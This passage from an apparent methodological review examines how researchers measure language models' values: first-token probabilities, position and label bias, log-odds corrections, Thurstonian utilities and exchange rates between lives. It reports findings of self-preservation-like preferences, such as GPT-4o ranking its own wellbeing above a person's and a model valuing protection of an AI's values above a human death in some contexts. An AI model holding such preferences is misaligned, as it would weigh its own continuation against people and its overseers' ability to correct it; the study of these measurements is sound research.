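In a follow-up (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Look at the Text*), several of the same researchers gave the same knowledge test to four models. The rate of mismatch between first-token readings and written answers ranged from 10.2% for a Mistral model to 56.8% for Gemma-7B. Changing the order of the options affected the written answers less than the first-token readings in every model except Mistral, where the two were equally stable. In the two models with mismatch above 50%, the written answers were less biased towards particular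 labels than the first-token readings, even after the researchers had corrected those readings for this bias.

Some of the mismatch arose simply because the Llama 2 models began every answer with a space and Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:" first. Reading the probabilities one or two tokens later helped slightly, but the written answers remained more stable.

### Tests on newer models

The problem has persisted in later models, though it varies greatly with the model and the prompt. Cappelletti and colleagues counted how often the most probable first token was a valid label on the same knowledge test, then counted again after starting the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:".

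| Model | Valid label first | Valid label first, with supplied beginning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |

Supplying the beginning of the answer can also change the choice. On a set of questions about moral decisions, it raised first-token accuracy in seven of eight models but lowered Gemma-7B's from 77.5% to 64.3%. A supplied beginning also makes it harder for the model to refuse or object to the question, as it might normally do when asked for its view on abortion.

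Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme failure in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question with options A to D, then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In all nine open-weight models, these numbers typically received less than half of the first-token probability. In one example, Qwen3-4B was about to answer the quoted question, so it gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths.

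Renormalizing turned those trillionths into an ordinary-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions a reader got right from those the reader got wrong. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the reply, the forecasts did somewhat better than chance. Few surveys of values use a prompt like this one, but a study that quotes a moral question and asks the model to rate someone else's answer could have the same problem.

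Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the options' probabilities before renormalizing. On Wasson and colleagues' moral questions, the total for the labels "1" and "2" averaged 0.9999 for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, 0.989 for Gemini and 0.984 for Llama 4. Their prompt was short and told the model to respond with only a number. A high total shows that the model will probably start its answer with a label, but its choice may still depend on how the options are arranged.

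*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families on predicting how particular people would answer political surveys. It reversed the order of the options, switched between letters and full text, and measured how well the answers agreed across these arrangements, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own answer. Forcing the first token to be one of the options raised first-token agreement to 0.53. In the smallest models, no method did better than 0.34. The models were predicting other people's answers, but a study of a model's own opinions would read its answers in the same way.

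### Separating preference from position and label

A model may choose "A" because it prefers the content of option A, because it tends to produce the letter "A", or because it tends to pick whatever comes first. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes most of the instability in models' choices to a tendency to produce particular letters, known as *label bias*. Position bias also contributed, but less regularly, and its effect depended on the model and the task.

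These biases can be large even when models write out their choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between two texts, such as two descriptions of a film. Across 27 runs, the share of choices decided by the order of the texts ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. In Wasson and colleagues' study, reversing the order changed either the ranking of moral principles or whether a consistent ranking existed in 26 of 30 comparisons.

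Researchers can separate preference from order by asking the question both ways round and working with log-odds. If option X has probability *p* against a single alternative, its log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The simplest model of the bias adds a constant for whichever option comes first:

log-odds of X when X is first = preference + bias

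log-odds of X when X is second = preference − bias

Suppose X has probability 0.9 when it is listed first and 0.3 when it is listed second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85. Their mean, 0.67, estimates the preference for X, and half their difference, 1.52, estimates the bias towards the first option. Without the bias, the model would choose X about 66% of the time. But the bias is more than twice as strong as the preference, so the model favours whichever option is listed first.

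Averaging the probabilities instead would give 0.6. *DIAL* (2026) proves that any order effect pulls this average towards one half. The shift grows with the bias. With a preference of 1 and a bias of 4, the two probabilities are 0.993 and 0.047. Their average is 0.52, which looks like indifference, while the mean log-odds correspond to 0.73.

Ignoring position can also hide a preference. *OSCAR* (2026) simulated a chooser whose true sensitivity to quality was 1. When the position effect was strong and the analysis ignored it, the estimate fell to 0.08. Including a term for position brought the estimate back to 1.

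If "A" always comes first, the bias of 1.52 combines position and label. To separate them, the researcher can also print the letters in the opposite order, so that "B" comes first. This makes four versions of the question. The following invented readings match the earlier example when the option that comes first has the label "A":

| Place and label of X | Probability of X | Log-odds of X |
| --- | --- | --- |
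| First, "A" | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| First, "B" | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| Second, "A" | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Second, "B" | 0.30 | −0.84 |

The mean of all four log-odds is again 0.68. The mean is 1.08 when X is first and 0.28 when it is second, so position bias is half the difference, or 0.40. The mean is 1.80 when X has the label "A" and −0.44 when it has "B", so label bias is 1.12 and accounts for most of the apparent bias toward the first option in this example.

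The same approach works for longer lists. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) assumes that the logit of option *i* in position *j* is cᵢ + bⱼ, where cᵢ is the preference and bⱼ is the advantage of that position. With K options, the researcher asks the question K times, moving the last option to the front each time. Every option then occupies every position once. Averaging the log probabilities of option *i* gives

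cᵢ + (b₁ + … + b_K)/K − a constant

The middle term and the renormalization constant are the same for every option, so they cancel when the researcher compares options, and only the preferences remain. If each letter keeps its place in the list, this also removes label bias.

### When preference and bias do not add

Statisticians used additive order effects long before language models. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) traces the idea to Davidson and Beaver, who in 1977 extended a standard formula for contests to include effects such as the advantage of playing white in chess. Their version gives every player the same advantage, but a strong player may benefit from it more than a weak one.

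The corresponding problem for values is that coming first may help one option more than the other. Perhaps a vivid description of a drowning child has much more influence when the model reads it before a dry sentence about taxes. Let b_X be the boost X gets from coming first and b_Y the boost Y gets. The mean log-odds then equal

preference + (b_X − b_Y)/2

If the model has no preference but b_X is 3 and b_Y is 1, the readings are 3 and −1. Their mean is 1, so the researcher would report a preference for X that comes entirely from the unequal boosts.

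Two readings can't expose this error, because some combination of preference and bias fits any two numbers exactly. The four versions in the table provide a partial check. Changing the label of X from "A" to "B" lowers its log-odds by 2.24 whether X is first or second, as it should if the effects add. Unequal drops, such as 4 and 1, would show that the additive model is wrong. But the check can miss unequal boosts like those in the drowning example, since they may be the same under both labels.

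The size of the bias can also vary from question to question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias changed with the options under comparison and affected choices mainly when the options were close in value. Even a constant bias would have most of its effect on close calls, since a bias of 1.52 can reverse only preferences weaker than that. A bias that varies between pairs doesn't distort the estimated preference as long as each option in a pair gets the same boost from the favored position. But because the bias can vary, a researcher shouldn't measure it on easy questions and subtract it from hard ones.

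Another problem with longer lists is that moving the last option to the front leaves most options with the same neighbours, as *AnyJev Technical Report* points out. The model processes the options together, so if "donate to charity" always follows "buy a yacht", the contrast may make the model more likely to choose it in nearly every version. Shuffling the list into many different orders would help, but it would take more queries.

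### Opinions that fade when the order changes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed how much a model's apparent survey answers can depend on the order of the options. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. With the options in their usual order, the models appeared to differ. GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with far too many or far too few women, depending on which sex was listed first.

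The researchers then averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The base models now gave every option about the same probability, whatever the question or the size of the model. Post-trained models' answers varied more between questions, but were still generally closer to uniform than to the US population's answers. GPT-4 matched the human data most closely, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

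A language model has no sex or health insurance, so it unsurprisingly has no firm answer to such questions. The same researchers therefore also examined opinion surveys, with about 1,500 questions from the United States and 2,300 from many countries. The groups of people that the models most resembled tended to be those whose own answers were closest to uniform.

A model that splits 50–50 on every yes-or-no question will look more like a group that splits 55–45 than one that splits 90–10, whatever the questions are about. Earlier research had found that base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, within their categories, these groups had the most evenly divided answers in those surveys. The models' apparent political sympathies may therefore have been a by-product of evenly split answers.

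However, the flat answers may understate the models' preferences. The researchers averaged probabilities, which pulls a real preference close to one half when a model is strongly biased towards "A", as many of these were. Averaging log-odds might have left a larger difference between the options. The original readings would still be unreliable, because they changed with the order of the options.

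Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in written answers, so the problem isn't confined to first-token probabilities. They asked five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the scale, so that it ran from "Not at all important" to "Very important", or had the model reply with the option's text instead of its number. Each change often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of reversing the scale for a difference between cultures.

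Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when the model doesn't have to choose. Earlier forced-choice research had concluded that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some of the 11 countries. When the researchers added a "No preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

GPT-4o may have no preference between the countries, in which case the forced choice recorded only how it breaks ties. But a developer would want an assistant to answer "No preference" to such a question, and training could produce that answer without removing a tendency that appears when the model has to choose. The two results are compatible, and neither is enough to show how GPT-4o would allocate aid.

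### What providers reveal

All these corrections require the label probabilities, which researchers can't always get. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the full distribution, but access for commercial models depends on the provider. Wasson and colleagues, who collected their data between January and April 2026, left out Anthropic's Claude because it provides no token probabilities. They used the 5 most probable tokens from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, the top 8 from Grok and the top 20 from Gemini.

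A short list of the most likely tokens is enough if it includes every label. If a label is missing, the researcher knows only that its probability cannot exceed either the lowest probability on the list or the total probability of all unlisted tokens. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the smaller of these two limits as the missing label's probability. This has little effect on a renormalized probability but can change log-odds substantially. Suppose "A" has probability 0.98 and the limit for "B" is 0.001. Using the limit gives log-odds of 6.9 for "A", but if the true probability of "B" is one in a million, the correct value is 13.8. If the log-odds for the other order are accurate, the average over both orders would be off by about 3.5.

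If no probabilities are available, the researcher has to sample answers and count them. A hundred answers estimate a probability of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.03, which is good enough for many purposes. But an option with a probability of one in a thousand won't appear in about 90% of sets of a hundred answers, so its log-odds remain unknown.

### Before and after reasoning

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The usual first-token method reads the labels before that reasoning, so it may measure a snap judgment that the model would later revise. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all the models that offered it. They acknowledge that this limits their conclusions, because models that reason before answering can give different answers.

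Khan and colleagues tested whether explaining their reasoning first changes models' answers when a choice involves values indirectly. GPT-4o had rewritten job applicants' cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated which applicant they preferred, either with no explanation or after explaining their reasoning. Asking for reasoning significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. The largest effect, on long-term versus short-term orientation, was 0.77 on the study's measure. By comparison, switching between comparing two letters and rating each one separately had an effect of at most 0.17.

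This doesn't establish that the reasoned answer is closer to the model's values. While writing an explanation, the model may take into account considerations missing from its quick rating, or it may move towards whichever answer is easiest to justify in writing. Ahnert and colleagues found that reasoning didn't consistently help models predict people's political answers, and sometimes made the predictions worse. They could check the predictions against human answers, but a study of a model's own values has no such answers to check against.

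Reading the label probabilities after the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Once the model has written "so honesty matters more here", the matching label may have a probability near 1, which mostly records the conclusion it has just reached. Another run could reason its way to loyalty. The overall chance of a choice is an average over all the chains of reasoning *r* that the model could write:

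P(choice) = Σ P(r) × P(choice | r)

Suppose 70% of the chains end in favour of honesty and 30% in favour of loyalty, and the label probability is 0.99 for whichever side the chain supports. The model would choose honesty about 70% of the time, but the probability of the honesty label after any single chain would be either 0.99 or 0.01. Estimating the 70% requires many complete chains, so the researcher no longer gets a graded answer from one query. The extra sampling is worthwhile when the aim is to learn what a reasoning assistant would advise, because its users will see the answer that follows the reasoning.

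## From pairwise choices to a scale of values

A forced choice shows which of two options a model picks, but not how that option compares with hundreds of other outcomes. To put many outcomes on one scale, researchers collect thousands of choices and fit a utility to each outcome.

### Fitting the scale

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces the method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published a law of comparative judgment in 1927. The idea is that judgments of the same thing vary from one occasion to the next, so each outcome needs a range of values rather than one number.

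Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this idea to language models. They give each outcome a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The formula treats every choice as if the model drew one value for each outcome, independently, and picked the larger. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The mean is the outcome's utility. The variance captures how much the judgment of that outcome fluctuates.

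Suppose "a new vaccine prevents malaria" has mean 1.0 and variance 0.36, and "a new national park opens" has mean 0.2 and variance 0.64. The means differ by 0.8 and the variances add up to 1, so the model should choose the vaccine with probability Φ(0.8), or 79% of the time. If both variances were 2, the vaccine would be just as far ahead on the scale, but the model would choose it less reliably, with probability Φ(0.4), or 66%.

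In practice, researchers know the choices and have to estimate the utilities from them. Software adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and standard deviation. A utility of 0 therefore doesn't mean that an outcome is worthless, and a utility of 2 doesn't mean an outcome is twice as good as one with a utility of 1.

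The formula can describe a model well only if its choices are roughly *transitive*. If a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, its choices form a cycle, and no three numbers can reproduce that cycle.

### How consistent the choices are

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes and tested 23 models on them, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. In each prompt, the researchers presented two outcomes as observations about the world, asked the model which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In the version of the study they presented at a conference later in 2025, they asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

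With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only 9,000 or so by default. They started with random pairs and fitted provisional utilities. Then they repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

Larger models' choices were more consistent. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues also report that the fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's favoured option in 92.0% of the pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for simulated random answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an average of 94.4% for seven newer models.

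The utilities barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options or placed the question after a long software-engineering task. These checks, run on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, make it unlikely that the ranking depends on one phrasing.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed results concern how many lives in one country are worth as much as one life in another. To calculate this, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of saving different numbers of people in each country, then fitted a curve:

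U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of people, and a and b are constants for that country. The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. If a is the same for countries X and Y, one life in X has the same utility as this many lives in Y:

exp((b_X − b_Y) / a)

If a is 0.5 and the two values of b differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about 10. If the true difference were 0.95, the rate would be 6.7, and if it were 1.35, the rate would be 14.9. The exponential turns small errors in utility into large errors in the exchange rate. If a differs between the countries, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake.

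The curves fitted closely in most cases, and the researchers dropped the rest. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o had only answered "A" or "B" to questions about which state of the world it preferred, though the description suggests it would let ten Americans die to save one person in Japan. A model might interpret such a question as a choice of whom to save, or as a choice of which news would be more welcome. In the second case, if the model assumes that patients in one country would probably have recovered anyway, the news that they were saved adds little, however much the model values their lives.

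Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts don't specify what the world is like to begin with, so each model can make its own assumptions. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to the observation that it has been cured. They found little distortion in practice and think the problem matters most when comparing models. For exchange rates, researchers could reduce the ambiguity by having each option state what happens to both groups.

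### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues ask each question with the options in both orders and pool the answers. A model that always answers "A" picks x in one order and y in the other, so its pooled result is 50–50. Critics objected that pooling makes this result look like a balanced judgment, when the model may be following a rule such as "pick A" without comparing the outcomes.

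The researchers replied in an appendix that always picking one position is how some models express indifference when they have to choose. A person who doesn't care which of two identical mugs to take may always take the one on the left. The appendix gives an example from GPT-4o, which chose between a sum of money and a car:

| Money offered | Answer with money as "A" | Answer with car as "A" | Reading |
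| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | B (car) | A (car) | prefers the car |
| $3,000 | A (money) | A (car) | indifferent |
| $10,000 | A (money) | B (money) | prefers the money |

The answers depend on the amount, so GPT-4o can't be picking A every time. The appendix also reports that pooling the two orders improved the fitted utilities' predictions of new choices across a wide range of models.

A simple bias could also explain both findings. A constant pull towards "A" reverses only weak preferences, so it would produce the same table. Pooling would still improve the predictions, because it removes much of the position effect, whatever its cause.

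Varying the amount of money in small steps would help separate the explanations. Suppose GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders for every amount from $1,500 to $8,000. If that meant indifference, $1,500 and $8,000 would each be as good as the car, and therefore as good as each other. But GPT-4o would presumably choose $8,000 over $1,500. Such a wide range would count against plain indifference, while a range of a few hundred dollars would fit it well.

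Even a wide range would have a second explanation, which is that competing priorities favour different options. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes this kind of conflict from indifference. A chooser with no settled way to weigh cash against mobility might find $3,000 and a car hard to compare, and an extra $500 wouldn't make the choice clear. Pooling produces the same 50–50 result for conflict, indifference and bias.

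Researchers could also examine pairs with a clear winner. If order effects come from indifference, position should have no effect in these pairs, because the model has a preference to express. A constant bias would still shift the log-odds by the same amount as in close pairs. With a preference of 4 and a bias of 1.5, both in log-odds, the better option would have a probability of 0.996 in one order and 0.924 in the other. Ten samples per order would often miss this difference, but researchers could see it in the token probabilities. *DIAL* already fits the order effect separately from the item scores, and researchers could fit one order effect for close pairs and another for clear ones.

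A third test is to allow the answer "No preference". If the model answers by position because it is indifferent, it should switch to "No preference" in those pairs and keep choosing in the others. Khan and colleagues report that high-level findings from Mazeika and colleagues didn't replicate once a model could choose indifference. The forced choices may have exaggerated the model's preferences, although training the model to avoid taking sides could also explain the result.

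The interpretation of choices decided by position can considerably change the size of a measured preference. In one experiment that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reanalyses, Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of comparisons involving its own product descriptions by position. It chose its own text 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time in the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders. If the model was indifferent in the other pairs, 63% is a fair summary of a mild preference. If position overrode a preference in those pairs, 63% is too low, but 83% may be too high because it leaves out the closest calls.

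### Testing for a ranking before averaging

Wasson and colleagues instead tested whether each set of choices was consistent with a ranking before combining any of them. The options in their task were much closer together than a kayak and an asteroid.

The study drew its options from moral foundations theory, which holds that people weigh several distinct moral concerns. It used seven principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for people's feelings and care for physical wellbeing. Each principle had example violations at six levels of severity. The most severe include a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and an American ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

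Seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers asked five models which violation in each pair was worse, at all six levels and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in total. They then applied three tests to the first-token probabilities in each set:

| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ranking | The higher-ranked violation has a probability of at least 0.5 in every pair | 36 of 60 |
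| One decisive ranking | The higher-ranked violation has a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | Some combination of complete rankings, each used a fixed share of the time, reproduces all 21 probabilities | 13 of 60 |

A mixture of rankings would describe a model that ranks loyalty high on some occasions and fairness high on others, but is consistent on each occasion. A model's choices can fail the test for a mixture even when they pass the test for one ranking. Suppose a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z. Every ranking in the mixture must then rate x worse than z, so the model should always judge x worse than z. If it does so only half the time, no mixture fits its choices, but they still pass the test for a single ranking with x worst, then y, then z.

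GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a decisive ranking in 6. DeepSeek had a single ranking in 9 sets but a decisive ranking in none, so its choices showed consistent but weak preferences.

Passing in 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance, since only about one set in 400 would form a ranking if the winner of each pair were random. The models' choices therefore have structure, but some of it may come from the order in which the options appear. If every prompt listed the principles in the same sequence, a model that always picked the first violation would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the sequence would reverse the ranking.

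Reversing the order changed 26 of the 30 results, some of them drastically. At the fourth level of severity, Grok ranked physical care as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other, and the rest of its ranking almost reversed. Both sets of choices passed the test for a single ranking, so passing that test is weak evidence of a moral priority unless the ranking also holds when the order changes.

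### How averaging can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, as many studies do at the start. Four of the five models now passed both the test for one ranking and the test for a mixture. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do.

This invented example has just three violations and two sets of choices:

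| Probability that … | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cruelty is judged worse than cheating | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| cheating is judged worse than disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| cruelty is judged worse than disloyalty | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

In set 1, cruelty beats cheating, cheating beats disloyalty and disloyalty beats cruelty. In set 2, the cycle is reversed. Neither set contains a ranking, and no mixture of rankings fits either one. But in the averages, cruelty beats both cheating and disloyalty, and cheating beats disloyalty, so a researcher who saw only the last column would report a ranking that appears in neither set.

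The same thing happened in the real data. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking in the averages didn't match the ranking in any individual set. The paper says the same of GPT-5.2, but its detailed results show GPT-5.2 using the average ranking at one of the six levels of severity. The mismatch was most striking for Gemini, whose averages fitted a mixture of rankings even though none of its 12 sets did.

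Averaging is biased towards finding mixtures. If two sets each fit a mixture, their average always does too, because combining the two mixtures gives another mixture. Averaging can therefore create a fit to a mixture but never destroy one, whereas it can either create or destroy a fit to a single ranking.

The average ranking could also reflect how severe the violations were. Human raters judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations at every level, sometimes by about a point on a five-point scale. A model could put physical care first because killing cats is worse than making a tactless joke, even if it doesn't prioritize physical care as a principle.

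Averaging over the two orders of one question is still reasonable when the researcher isn't interested in the effect of position, because the question is the same. But averaging over different violations assumes that the model has one priority that applies to all of them, and whether it does is what the researcher is trying to find out. Mazeika and colleagues mostly averaged over orders and repetitions, so their results are less exposed to this problem. Their outcomes were also much further apart, such as an asteroid impact and a kayak, and so easier to rank consistently, which helps to explain why they found so few cycles.

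### One ranking or several

Some cycles are too systematic to be random errors. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items. In two subjective tasks, the models judged which joke was funnier and which person a self-driving car should sacrifice. In the other two, which had correct answers, they compared the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

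In the car task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Across models and tasks, the choices departed from a single ranking by more than random variation would explain, even with the wording and order of the prompt held fixed.

The test assumes that every item's value fluctuates by the same amount. If so, whenever y beats z, x must beat z at least as reliably as it beats y. In their Thurstonian model, Mazeika and colleagues allow each outcome its own variance, so an unusually variable z can break this rule without changing the ranking. Such a violation doesn't count against their formula, but a true cycle like the one with the athlete does, because the formula always gives the outcome with the higher mean a probability above one half.

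Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model combines several internally consistent rankings. Voting theorists have long known that combining such rankings can produce cycles. If a third of voters rank x, y, z, another third y, z, x and the rest z, x, y, then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z and two thirds prefer z to x. A formula with several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a formula with one. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car task, while GPT-OSS 20B needed the equivalent of almost four.

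A mixture of rankings can approximate choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly, so this result need not contradict Wasson and colleagues' finding that a mixture seldom fitted. They tested whether any mixture could reproduce the probabilities exactly, whereas Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings predict new choices better than one, and allowed for some random answers.

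The extra rankings don't necessarily represent competing values, either. On the population task, describing OLMo 3 7B's choices took the equivalent of nearly five rankings. A city has only one population, so these rankings probably reflect confusion or different ways of guessing. Similar confusion could produce several rankings in a moral task.

### Exchange rates in different contexts

Models usually make choices as part of a larger task, such as writing an article. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tested whether a model's utilities stay the same when the task changes. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, made over 1.2 million choices between outcomes in total. They did so while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task specified. Before choosing, a model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning suited to the task.

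The utilities part of the study used 50 outcomes, covering human lives, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, world events and the model's own survival. The researchers compared every pair and fitted Thurstonian utilities separately for each context, fixing "no change" at zero each time.

The broad ordering changed little across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in any two contexts, where 1 means identical rankings. Much of this agreement comes from easy comparisons, since the models nearly always ranked saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above owing it. However, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

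Exchange rates, which this study defines as the ratios of two outcomes' utilities, were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The ratio between the utilities of money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values or design above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. This was true for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other contexts.

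Some of this variation would occur even if context had no effect. The largest of five noisy estimates is always bigger than the smallest, and a ratio can change a lot when one of the utilities is close to zero. The 2.47 is therefore better read as a reason for caution about quoting a single rate than as a precise measure of context's effect.

But noise is unlikely to explain everything. In the same study's country comparisons, changing the context significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of tests. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance. All five models also shifted in the same direction, ranking countries of the Global South relatively higher when writing a video script than on average, and relatively lower when no task was specified.

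### Measurement error or part of the disposition

If these shifts are measurement error around a single set of utilities, averaging over many contexts would bring a researcher closer to those utilities. Averaging works best if the errors are unrelated to one another and cancel out, which is doubtful here because the shifts have a consistent direction. The choice of contexts to average would also be arbitrary. Leaving the context out doesn't solve the problem. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the prompt with no task produced some of the most unusual rankings, along with reasoning that read like a formal essay.

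The alternative is to treat context as part of the disposition. People's values often work this way. Someone may be scrupulously honest with patients but bluff at poker. "Honest where others rely on it" describes both behaviours better than an average level of honesty would.

That defence is weaker when the context is irrelevant to the outcomes being compared. Poker changes what the other players expect, but a life is worth the same in a school essay as in a news article. A model whose exchange rates depend on the format may be predicting what a typical student or video presenter would write. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* doesn't distinguish between a change in the model's preferences and a change in its guess about what the user expects.

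To help determine whether a shift in a model's choices between contexts reflects its values, researchers could fit one set of utilities to choices made in news articles and another to choices pooled from all contexts. They could then test how well each set predicts the model's choices in new journalistic tasks, such as writing headlines or choosing which story to lead with. If the news utilities predict better, the dependence on context is a stable feature of the model and belongs in the description of its values. If they predict no better than the pooled utilities, the shift was probably an accident of the original prompt.

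On present evidence, a model's ranking of saving lives above receiving money persists across wordings and tasks, so it meets two of the requirements for a value disposition. An exchange rate, such as one life being worth ten others, does not persist in the same way. It may describe what a model does with one prompt, but a researcher who wants to know how an assistant would advise a charity should measure the rate in that setting.

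### Why a coherent ranking may not be a value

Random answers would almost never produce so few cycles, so something about the model must be ordering the outcomes, which could be a value or could be knowledge. Chawla and colleagues used the same kind of forced choice to ask which of two cities was larger, and one ranking was enough to describe the answers of both Gemma models. Those answers are not evidence that Gemma favours large cities. A model might likewise rank states of the world by its knowledge of how good most people consider them.

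This explanation also fits the trend with model size. Mazeika and colleagues found that models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge had more coherent utilities, and that these utilities were more similar across models. They interpret this as value systems emerging, and suspect that overlapping training data makes the systems similar. But a more capable model should apply any criterion more consistently, and two models that had learned the same facts about popular opinion would also agree with each other.

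Role-play provides further evidence that coherence can come from knowledge. The same researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The model can evidently produce a different orderly set of preferences for each character. Its utilities without such an instruction may belong to one more character, the default assistant. That character's preferences would still matter because people use the assistant, but they might not persist when a user asks for a different role.

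Mazeika and colleagues use "utility" in the decision-theory sense, in which any agent with complete and transitive preferences has a utility function, however those preferences arose. In that sense, their results are direct evidence of values. Beyond rankings, they found that in larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, and a simple classifier could predict an outcome's utility from the network's hidden states. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

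These findings make it harder to dismiss the utilities as a by-product of the "A or B" format. They are less useful for distinguishing values from knowledge, because a model that has learned what people want can also predict roughly how they would value a 50% chance of getting it. Its hidden states would have to encode that knowledge too. Naming a painting is still an answer to a hypothetical question, so it does not show whether utilities guide a model's actions.

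A poor fit wouldn't rule out values either. Mazeika and colleagues note that utilities are an awkward way to express absolute rules. A model that refuses to lie whatever the benefit would need an infinitely negative utility for lying, yet such a rule is clearly a value. Wasson and colleagues treat a consistent ranking as necessary for weighing moral principles against each other, but not as proof that a model does so.

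Researchers could test the knowledge explanation by asking the model about every pair twice, once for its own preference and once for what most people would prefer. If the two answers match, the choice could reflect either a value or a belief about public opinion. The informative pairs are those where the answers consistently differ, especially if they differ whichever option comes first and across several tasks.

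## What a refusal rate measures

When a model refuses a request, it withholds help that someone has asked for. This is closer to the conduct that values should influence than a forced choice, in which the model states a preference between hypothetical outcomes. A high refusal rate on harmful requests may partly reflect an aversion to harm, but it also depends on which requests researchers send, how they sample the replies and what they count as a refusal.

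### From requests to a rate

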